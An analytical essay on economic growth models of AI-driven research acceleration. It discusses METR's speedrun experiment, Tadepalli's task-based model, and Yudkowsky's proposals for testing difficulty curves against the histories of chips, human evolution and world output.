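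METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) reports a completed but non-randomised experiment with AI labour. The experiment uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated that each 1% improvement took human contestants about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's estimates for the other entries. This cost hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which would put β near 0 over that range. A β of 0 would make r infinite for any positive λ. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimate omits research that contestants borrowed from published papers.

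It then let six AI models work on the contest's code from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. At $2,500 per 1%, $10,000 of human work would have made the program 4% faster.

At smaller budgets, the best agents could match people. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The values depend heavily on the cost of human work. If human work costs only $1,000 per 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

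Compute doesn't seem to have limited the agents. They had 32 graphics processors throughout, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contestants had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contest's maintainer said that the agents mostly adjusted settings, and judged that only about half of their improvement was worth adopting.

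So for these models, spending more on AI labour quickly brought diminishing returns. This is evidence against treating A × K as equivalent to human research effort, at least in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about σ, because METR didn't vary labour and compute separately. In the speedrun, a full experiment takes less than two minutes, whereas a test near the size of the largest AI models can cost millions of dollars. Later models may also do better, and a person working with an agent might achieve more than either alone.

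*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to separating the inputs. It compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Each run has a fixed budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor, so a better score has to come from choosing or interpreting experiments better. Repeating the test with budgets of 4, 40 and 400 hours would show how much compute a better choice of experiments can replace.

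## How the ability of the researchers enters the model

The law of idea production describes research effort by a single number, I. In the last part of the 2013 proposal, Yudkowsky also wanted the model to include the engineers' own ability, which differs from a chimpanzee's and from natural selection's.

One way to include ability is to give each researcher a weight. If a leading researcher counts as 100 and a first-year student as 1, then 100 students supply as much effort as the leading researcher. Raising the total to the power λ doesn't change this, because the law adds up the weights first. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that if weights add up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's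 original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Modellers still weight researchers by ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The pace of progress in the model is the AI's research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. The paper assumes, rather than estimates, that productivity rises tenfold between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under this formula, the weaker system needs 100 times the compute to progress as fast as the stronger one.

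Weighting researchers by ability is reasonable for some kinds of research. Natural selection is a far weaker designer than any engineer, but it produced the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. For other work, adding more researchers of low ability doesn't help. Yudkowsky argues that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. METR's speedrun experiment is weak evidence of something similar for AI, since two of the models tested found no lasting improvements. Ability therefore seems to multiply a researcher's output on some tasks and to determine whether the researcher can do others at all.

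### More minds, faster minds, larger minds or better minds

Robin Hanson's main scenario for the future is an economy of emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a skilled worker almost immediately, so the number of workers would grow very fast. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities. The same computing power could run faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds, and he ranked the returns informally as

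quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky's argument for speed over quantity comes from computer science. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by switching between their tasks, but ten slow processors can't always match a fast one, because some steps need the result of the step before. Research also has steps that depend on earlier results. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have hired twice as many researchers, but it didn't. Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to build on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel may instead have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company.

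Faster thought helps less when researchers have to wait for equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky argues that such fields are exceptions, since most laboratories close at night and would stay open if equipment were the main limit. By the same test, an AI company whose processors run experiments all night is limited at least partly by its equipment.

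We have less evidence on the effect of brain size. If we split a processor into ten poorly connected parts, they can do no better than the original on any problem and will do worse on many. Yudkowsky therefore guesses that a researcher with a brain four times as large would be worth more than four ordinary researchers, but he admits to "considerable handwaving". Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain some of that. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better design. He argues that if size were enough, evolution would have got from *Australopithecus* to modern humans much faster, because the size of an organ can change quickly.

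Size and design probably also increase each other's value. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so natural selection would have shrunk it if better design had only allowed a smaller brain to do the same work. Instead the brain grew, so better design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The same happens in chess, where newer versions of Stockfish gain more from each doubling of compute than older ones did. But the fossil evidence concerns survival and reproduction, and it doesn't provide a number that a model of research could use.

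Yudkowsky's evidence about quality comes from chimpanzees and software. He says that in any field where computers are visibly improving, new algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat old algorithms on a new one. Later tests partly support this, since design contributed more than hardware for SAT solvers and Stockfish but less for linear programming.

Yudkowsky's evidence that a group's ability scales badly with its size includes Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and another master advised it. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He was also reading the team's online discussions, and Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that this substantially weakens the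 evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players, and a majority vote may be a poor way to combine their ideas. The game is therefore better evidence about how people pool their work than about what 5,000 copies of a strong player could do, since the copies would all have the same skills.

In response to a draft of the 2013 report, Hanson said that he had left these factors out of his formal model but did not consider them negligible. He added that models usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that these omissions all make the model predict growth that is too slow, because faster, larger and better minds would each speed growth up.

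Hanson's model has a single kind of labour, so it leaves out things that slow research down, such as the wait for experiments, as well as things that speed it up. Whether its prediction is too low depends on the relative size of these effects, and the ranking doesn't give their sizes.

### Growing labour and growing intelligence

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when A measures efficiency, the feedback equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers increase in number but do not become more intelligent.

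Ord considers the model something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably combines this with increasing their number. But the model is a lower bound only if AI systems can already do all of the research. If some of the work still needs people, the number of AI researchers can double many times without much effect, and actual growth may be slower than in the model.

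Earlier equations also concerned speed and numbers more than intelligence. Ord traces them back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 described a version of the 36-month calculation in which the first doubling takes two years and progress reaches infinity after four. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that progress can reach infinity in a finite time even if computers don't double in speed with every generation. If the first generation takes two years and the nth takes 1/n² as long, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth takes 1/n as long, the total time has no limit. Ray Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, in which A never reaches infinity. It would apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A.

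These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. Suppose each round takes six months and adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. The continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after six months. With separate rounds, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first two years, and to about 10 trillion after three years, but stays finite. Ord proves that A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

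More intelligent researchers may achieve a larger improvement in each round, while faster ones shorten the round. Mathematically, capability can become infinite only if the rounds get shorter, so speed seems more important than intelligence. The distinction matters much less for forecasting, because even a ten-trillion-fold improvement in three years would run into physical limits.

A model of growing intelligence would need a way to measure intelligence, and Ord notes that researchers don't agree on one. Tadepalli instead measures the share of AI research that AI systems can do.

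### A model with separate tasks

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI systems can do only a share, α, which he calls capability. Efficiency is how much work AI systems do per unit of compute on the tasks they can do. Multiplying efficiency by the compute that runs the systems gives total AI labour, X, measured in human researchers. The number of human researchers, L, and the compute both stay fixed.

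The tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one only partly makes up for doing little of another. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is therefore below 1. If people work only on the tasks AI can't do, total research effort is

I = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one half, this simplifies to I = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L). Setting L to 1 gives the following amounts of research effort, compared with 1 for people alone.

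| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort only fourfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour is ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% of the tasks barely raises research effort, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. At 99%, people also work on tasks that AI can do, and total effort is AI labour plus human labour (X + L), or 11 times human labour.

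To add feedback, Tadepalli lets both quantities depend on the level of AI technology, A. Efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). With unlimited AI labour, effort would equal L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), so this ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Actual effort can't outgrow either the supply of AI labour or the ceiling, so in the long run it grows at the slower of the two rates. Substituting each into the law of idea production gives two measures of returns:

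efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

For example, take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which led to infinity in 4.5 years when AI could do all the research. Let η be 1, μ be 0.25 and σ be 0.5. The efficiency returns are still 1.5, but the capability returns are only 0.75. In the long run, the growth rate of A falls by about 7% with each doubling of A, because the set of tasks that need people doesn't shrink fast enough.

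A σ below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion in this model, even though the number of people is fixed, because people are needed for a shrinking share of the work. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 does rule out an explosion when the number of experiments is fixed.

### From time horizons to growth rates

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the change in α from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. He assumes a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes task lengths have a Pareto tail, meaning the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k).

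He estimates k at 1.31 from 96 tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete. Each time the horizon doubles, AI therefore takes over 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work that still needs people. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of this growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute, which may not keep growing during an explosion driven by software alone.

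Tadepalli then divides by the growth of research effort, which he measures by the number of staff at AI companies. It grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. With σ at 0.61, a value he takes from GATE, the calculation is

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. For efficiency, he averages four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The average rate is 0.92 a year, so

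efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. Both returns were above 1, as an explosion requires, in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

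Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose as well as on the model, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The median capability return across the draws was 2.01, well below his main estimate of 3.45, because that estimate uses values of k and σ from the upper parts of their ranges. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

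### How the results change with the inputs

Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows how close the efficiency returns are to the threshold.

| Change | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Give the four efficiency estimates equal weight | 0.92 | 3.45 |
| Count experimental compute as research effort | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Lower k to 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Lower σ to 0 | 1.07 | 1.3 |
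| Lower both k and σ | 1.07 | 0.5 |

The four efficiency estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Tadepalli gives half of the total weight to the highest, which comes from the falling prices of running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other three concern training, and only this one measures the cost of running a finished AI system. That is a good reason to favour it, but it covers few models and a short period.

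Both returns are also estimated as ratios of growth rates, the shortcut that proved misleading for Stockfish. The growth rates don't cover the same years either. The staff figures start in late 2022, the running-cost estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012.

The estimate of k rests on very little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. The estimate also depends on the shortest task included in the fit. It is 0.52 for tasks above one hour, 0.73 above two and 1.31 above four, whereas a true Pareto tail would give about the same k each time. The rise may come from the way METR built its tests, since some of the long tasks had an eight-hour limit and most of the longest had no human times. It may also mean that the tail isn't Pareto.

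The condition for an explosion concerns the long run, so it depends on tasks much longer than any in the data. Tasks that take a person more than 2,000 hours, about a year of work, make up 0.02% of all research hours if k is 1.31, but between 1% and 2% if k is 0.52. We can't tell from METR's tasks which is closer to the truth, because they have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and a year-long research project usually has neither.

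A task's length may also be a poor guide to the ability it requires. An experienced researcher might choose the right problem in ten minutes, while a routine data-cleaning job takes a week. If AI systems learn to do the routine job first, a longer time horizon will overstate the share of research they can do.

The model also assumes, without direct evidence, that η and μ are constant. A constant μ means that AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining work with each doubling of A, but never all of it. If 1% of the work always needed people, the model would rule out a lasting explosion, but with σ at 0.61 the ceiling on research effort would still be about 130,000 times what people achieve alone. Growth could therefore accelerate enormously before it eventually slows. AI might instead take over all the tasks, a case that Tadepalli says needs a different model.

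Compute enters the model only as the hardware that runs AI researchers. The model leaves out experiments and the compute that trains new systems, except that Tadepalli removes the contribution of training compute from the past growth of time horizons. That correction may be too small. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains from better algorithms grew with training compute. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued when compute stopped growing, software would improve by about 0.09 a year, and the capability returns would fall to about 0.24. This is a pessimistic case, because researchers with fixed compute might look for different improvements.

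### What the model leaves out about ability

The task model deals with only part of the objection about Radford. Human researchers are still interchangeable in it, since L counts their hours and everyone can do every task equally well, so some number of students still equals Radford. Among AI systems, quantity can replace ability except on tasks that a system can't do at all. Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it more cheaply as the same thing, and considers this more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole.

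This matters most for AI systems that surpass people. If a system becomes better than the best human researchers at choosing what to investigate, this enters the model only as higher efficiency on that task, as if more copies of an ordinary researcher were doing it. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. This treatment also means that better-designed minds, which Yudkowsky ranked highest, have no separate effect once AI can do everything people can.

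Better data could replace some of the assumptions about capability. Anthropic has sorted its research and development on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it, but has published only the totals. With the ratings for each category at several dates, a modeller could calculate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking without using time horizons or assuming a distribution of task lengths.

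## Testing one model against several growth histories

The estimates of r so far each come from a single field, and they run from about 0.25 for American productivity to 3.5 for SAT solvers. Yudkowsky wanted a model that has to agree with many histories at once, and proposed three steps towards it:

1. Turn each person's position into explicit growth curves, exact enough that anyone can calculate their consequences, and state which past observations would refute which curves.
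2. Put the positions into one common model, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them.
3. Start from a broad set of models, give more weight to simple and regular ones, update the weights on history, and calculate forecasts from the result.

He also asked people to state how they think the curves constrain each other. For example, he expects engineers to find no design problem harder than natural selection did, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times because the intermediate stages are hard to evolve, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel.

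### Ruling out curves and fitting a curve

A statistician fitting a curve finds the values of λ and β that best match the record and forecasts from those values alone. Yudkowsky thought this often assumes more knowledge than we have. For example, nobody knows exactly how hard it was for natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He would keep every combination of curves that the historical record hasn't ruled out, so the forecast would cover the full range of their predictions.

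Refutation alone doesn't favour a model that predicted the record precisely over a vague one that allows almost anything, but Bayesian updating does. Suppose one model spreads its prediction for chip growth evenly between 0 and 100% a year, and another spreads it evenly between 30 and 40%. If growth turns out to be 35%, the narrower model's weight rises tenfold relative to the other's. If growth is 50%, its weight falls to zero.

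To apply the procedure, a modeller first has to say what the output, the input and the worker are in each history.

| History | Output | Input | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | Research spending divided by wages | Engineers, with ever better computers |
| Human evolution | Mental ability, judged from brain size and tools | Selection on brains, added up over time | Natural selection |
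| World economy | Total production | Researchers, or everyone alive | People |

### Computer chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling every two years, which the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) converts into a constant growth rate of 35% a year. If the period is 44 years, density doubled 22 times and rose about 4-million-fold.

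Dividing growth rates gave a misleading r for Stockfish because its progress was slowing down. Chip density grew at a steady rate, so here the shortcut is sound:

r = ln(4.2 million) / ln(18) = 15.2 / 2.9 ≈ 5.3

Making the period four years longer or shorter changes r by about 0.5. With λ = 1, β is 0.19, and each doubling of density takes about 14% more effort than the one before.

We can now test several positions against the chip record. The last column covers the case in which the researchers run on the chips they design and their effort rises in proportion to density.

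| Position | λ and β | Density growth as effort rises 18-fold | Growth when chips run the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law follows the calendar | 0 and 0 | Stays at 35% a year | Stays at 35% a year |
| Effort matters, difficulty is constant | 1 and 0 | Rises 18-fold | Infinite at a finite date |
| Difficulty rises slowly | 1 and 0.19 | Stays at 35% a year | Infinite at a finite date |
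| Difficulty rises fast | 1 and 2 | Settles at about 3% a year | Slows down |

The record refutes both the fast rise in difficulty and constant difficulty, which is the assumption behind the 36-month calculation. It is consistent with the other two positions, which lead to very different forecasts.

Yudkowsky argued more generally that any regular difficulty curve that prevents an explosion would falsely imply that human engineers could only improve chips more slowly than exponentially. This is wrong under the law of idea production. When effort grows exponentially, A grows exponentially at r times effort's growth rate, whether r is 5 or 0.5. When effort is constant, A grows more slowly than exponentially for every positive β, including values that would produce an explosion. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the growth curve whether the model would produce an explosion.

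The speed of growth in chip density constrains r. If r were 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort would have raised density only about fourfold in the long run, since √18 is 4.2. If r were 1, density would have risen 18-fold, and a 4-million-fold rise in density would have required a 4-million-fold rise in effort. Carl Shulman made much the same point when he remarked that Intel does not employ 343 million people. A difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would have made progress far slower than it was, so the chip data support a version of the claim, even though it fails as a matter of logic.

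This conclusion can hold even if the measure of effort is far off. The count of researchers leaves out help from other sciences and from the computers engineers use to design chips. If that help made each unit of effort 100 times as productive, effective effort rose 1,800-fold and r is 2.0. For r to fall to 1, the help would need to have made each unit more than 200,000 times as productive.

The conclusion is less secure if effort hardly matters. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.02, r is only 0.5, yet growth would have slowed from 35% to about 27% a year over the whole period, because with values so close to zero the model is almost the same as one in which progress depends only on time. Multiplying effort by 18 would then have made progress only 3% faster. Chip companies are unlikely to have paid for so many researchers if they achieved so little, but this argument relies on the companies' judgement,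 not on the growth curves. The problem is common. Erdil and colleagues consider rejecting λ = 0 the minimum test for any measure of effort, and report that often no available measure passes it.

The chip record also shows why ruling out curves gives different forecasts from fitting one. An r of 5.3 fits λ = 1 and β = 0.19 as well as it fits λ = 0.2 and β = 0.038. If the researchers were software running on the chips and growth started at 35% a year, density would reach infinity after 3.5 years with the first combination and 18 years with the second. A forecaster who keeps both combinations can say that progress would accelerate without choosing a date, as fitting a single curve would require.

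Even the forecast of acceleration assumes that thinking is the only input to research. If research also needs a fixed supply of experiments, and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, σ, is 1, an r of 5.3 is still high enough for acceleration as long as thinking has a weight of more than about 19% in research effort. If σ is below 1, progress would eventually slow, as in Whitfill and Wu's model.

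### Human evolution

Natural selection doesn't get better at improving brains as brains improve. The intelligence of *Homo erectus*, for example, had no influence on which mutation came next. The evolution of the brain therefore lacks the kind of feedback expected from AI, which should make the difficulty curve easier to see.

By Yudkowsky's figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. This example assumes that ability doubled in each step and that λ is 1. If selection on brains was equally strong throughout, the second doubling took 0.56 times as much effort as the first, so 2^β = 0.56 and β is −0.8. If selection was ten times as strong during the second step, the second doubling took 5.6 times as much effort as the first, and β is 2.5. Nobody has measured the strength of selection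 or shown that ability doubled in either step.

Selection on brains probably got stronger, as Yudkowsky accepts, because hominids competed more on intelligence as they did more with their brains. But he gives several reasons why stronger selection can't hide a steep rise in difficulty.

His best argument comes from the mathematics of mutations. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had given a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would almost have stopped.

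This limits how far the advantage of each successful mutation can have fallen, but not how rare such mutations became. In Kortum's model of research, difficulty rises only because successes become rarer. Fitness is also only loosely linked to intelligence. If hominids preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large reproductive advantage, and Yudkowsky concedes that this would weaken his case.

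He also points out that selection can't speed up every kind of change. If one gene is useful only when another is present, the other has to become common first. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, and the human brain still looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Finally, he argues that if returns had diminished steeply, other species should have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the rest, whereas no other animal is close to human intelligence. But humans are only one case, and a species that gets ahead may also stop its rivals from catching up.

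The evolutionary record is also biased, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody on them to study its history. Yudkowsky compares the survivors to lockpickers who have to open five locks in five hours, although each lock normally takes longer than that. The few who succeed spend about as long on a lock that takes ten hours on average as on one that takes a hundred. An extremely difficult step could therefore go unnoticed in the fossil record. But such steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years since *Australopithecus*. The bias mostly affects what we can infer about earlier stages.

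Yudkowsky concludes that ability grew at least in proportion to the total amount of selection. In the law of idea production, growth in exact proportion to accumulated effort means that β is 1. If λ is also 1, then r is 1, the threshold for an explosion. So even if we accept all his arguments, the evolutionary evidence rules out only values of β above 1. With λ = 1, that leaves open everything from exponential growth to an explosion, and with λ below 1, it also leaves open some values of r below the threshold. The result also depends on the scale used for ability. If useful ability grows as the square of whatever is measured from the fossils, β is halved and r doubles.

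### World output

There are two common descriptions of economic history. In Hanson's description, which Yudkowsky cites, output grew exponentially for long periods, and each new period had a much shorter doubling time than the last. In the other, growth accelerated continuously. Ord describes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population followed the hyperbolic rule over the last million years, with a growth rate roughly proportional to its size.

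The law of idea production can generate such growth without any AI, because people have ideas and better technology used to support more people. Suppose that production is A × L^(1−a), where L is the population and a is the weight of land, which is fixed. Production per person is then A × L^(−a). If the population always grows until people have just enough to live on, L rises as A^(1/a). Substituting this into the law, with research effort proportional to L, gives

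growth rate of L ∝ L^(λ − aβ)

Growth is hyperbolic if r is above a. If a is one quarter, an r of 0.3 is enough, whereas AI that improves its own efficiency needs an r above 1. The threshold is lower here because doubling productivity eventually supports 16 times as many people.

Modern growth looks different because higher output no longer leads to a proportionally larger population. Without that feedback from output to population, the same law produces exponential growth when effort grows exponentially. One set of parameters could therefore produce both past hyperbolic growth and today's exponential growth, which is the kind of unification Yudkowsky hoped for.

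The sizes don't match as well as the shapes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, or 3.3% a year, while technological progress stayed roughly constant. If productivity grew by 1.4% a year, as in the United States after 1948, r is 0.42. With λ = 1 and a = ¼, the population's growth rate should then have risen as L^0.41. A population 1,000 times as large would have grown 17 times as fast, compared with about 1,000 times as fast under Kremer's rule.

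The choice of input explains much of the gap. In Kremer's history everybody supplies ideas, whereas the modern figure counts only researchers, whose number has grown much faster than the population. World population grew by about 1.5% a year over the same 90 years. Counting everyone raises r to 0.94, and a population a thousand times larger would then grow about 160 times as fast. However, this count implies that shifting millions of people into research achieved nothing, which is hard to believe.

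Researchers may also have become less able on average. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the most able people go into research first, so expanding the profession lowers its average ability. Effective effort would then have grown more slowly than the head count, and r would be higher. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) used Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research had risen sharply, which challenges the idea that research has become less productive. It attributes stagnating productivity to rivals' innovations, which make earlier research obsolete sooner. If this is right, low productivity growth is poor evidence of a high β.

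Hanson's description puts a stricter condition on the model. For growth to stay exponential while a larger population supplies more ideas, r has to equal a exactly, and something else has to change at each transition. This doesn't refute the model, since the population might have responded to technology in some other way, but constant parameters can't explain his transitions. A modeller could instead add random shocks to the hyperbolic rule and treat a sudden acceleration as partly luck. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which account is right.

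Kremer's pattern therefore rules out values of r below a (about one quarter in this example) but leaves open whether r is above or below 1. World history also provides no test of what happens when the workers themselves change, because all known technological progress came from human brains of essentially the same design.

### Hidden difficulty curves

No single r fits these histories. Chips need a value of about 5, modern productivity needs one below 1, and Stockfish's best estimate is 0.825. The obvious response is to give each field its own difficulty curve, but that can make the model impossible to refute. Replace A^β in the law with an arbitrary function, D(A):

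(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ I^λ / D(A)

For any history in which A keeps rising, we can make the model fit perfectly by setting D(A) to θ I^λ divided by the observed growth rate, however we measured effort. But the model then predicts nothing, because D could take any value at levels of A that nobody has reached yet. For example, it could rise steeply when AI systems take over the research.

The choice of input gives a modeller similar freedom. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors, who had to abandon some histories, such as the falling price of light. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom's team did not know how to count the relevant research. They could therefore include only fields where somebody could construct a plausible measure of effort, and these may not be typical.

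### Sharing parameters between fields

One remedy is to let each field have its own parameters but assume they all come from a common distribution. The estimates of r for chips, Stockfish, American productivity and the four other kinds of software have a typical value of about 1.4. If r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of new fields should have an r between 0.5 and 4, and about three in five should have an r above 1.

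That calculation is crude, since A measures different things in the seven fields and several of the estimates are uncertain. It also comes close to drawing AI's growth curve at random from past ones, a method Yudkowsky rejects. A better version would predict each field's β from features measured independently of its growth record. McNerney and colleagues' model does this in principle, because it derives β from how many parts of a design each change affects. Engineers could count those parts for a chip and for a chess program before looking at either growth record.

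### Penalising irregular curves

Another remedy is to give less weight to difficulty curves with sudden bends. Yudkowsky considers a scenario in which engineers need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Engineers could still be faster than natural selection at both stages, so his rule about the two curves allows this scenario. But evolution needed far longer for the first stage than for the second, and nothing we have observed suggests that engineers would find the second harder. He therefore thinks the scenario very unlikely.

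A penalty can discourage bends without forbidding them. For example, suppose that chip difficulty rose smoothly through 22 doublings, and that each doubling has the same unknown chance of a sharp bend. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance of a bend at the next doubling at 1/24, or about 4%, and the chance of at least one in the next ten at 10/33, or about 30%. A bend at the exact moment when AI takes over is therefore unlikely, but a later one is plausible, and progress could speed up a good deal before that later bend.

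The assumption of a smooth past is doubtful for chips. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep Moore's law on schedule. Chip density would then rise smoothly even if the difficulty of increasing it didn't, and the bends would appear only in research spending. There may also be physical reasons to expect a bend. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that Moore's law faces both rising costs and physical limits, and that the two are hard to separate. A modeller shouldn't penalise a bend that physicists predicted independently.

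The equations a modeller starts with also affect what counts as regular. Ord shows that if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of dA/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. This is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for both f(A) = A and Kurzweil's A log A. Kurzweil's case lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and someone who considers only powers of A will never find it, however much data they have. Yudkowsky insists that the starting set be broad enough to include something like the truth, but a broader set also increases the risk of overfitting.

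### Predicting withheld data

The most direct protection is to fit the model to part of the record and test whether it predicts the rest. Erdil and colleagues did this by holding out the last fifth of Stockfish's record. For chips, one could fit λ and β to data up to 1995 and predict how much effort later doublings required. A model with a free difficulty curve would fail this test because it makes no prediction beyond 1995.

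Withholding an entire field is a harder test. Without chips, the other six estimates of r give two-to-one odds that a new field's value lies between about 0.4 and 2.8. The estimate for chips is 5.3, well outside that range. One miss at those odds doesn't refute the assumption that the fields share a common distribution, but it suggests that the range for a new field, such as AI research, should be wider than the six estimates alone indicate.

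### How far the three steps have got

This work has advanced furthest in turning positions into equations. Felten, Davidson, Whitfill and Wu, and Tadepalli have written down conditions under which AI progress would or would not accelerate, but they say much less about which growth histories would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky's ranking of more, faster, larger and better minds still has no numbers.

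The law of idea production now serves as a common model, with σ added for research that needs several inputs. Erdil and colleagues applied it to six fields, but they estimated each one separately and did not include evolution or long-run world output. Yudkowsky asked for a table that checks every position against every history, which would also need a way to compare A between fields.

Researchers have tried only parts of the last step. The Bayesian estimates for software update a broad prior, but use only one growth rate per field as evidence. Tadepalli didn't weight his 200,000 random combinations of inputs by how well they reproduce the history of chips or the world economy. Yudkowsky thought the whole project would take at least a doctoral thesis, and warned that a finished simulation might not settle the argument, since macroeconomists have many formal models and still disagree. He would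 trust the result more if someone could restate its reasoning in simple terms, and if small changes to the model didn't change the answer.
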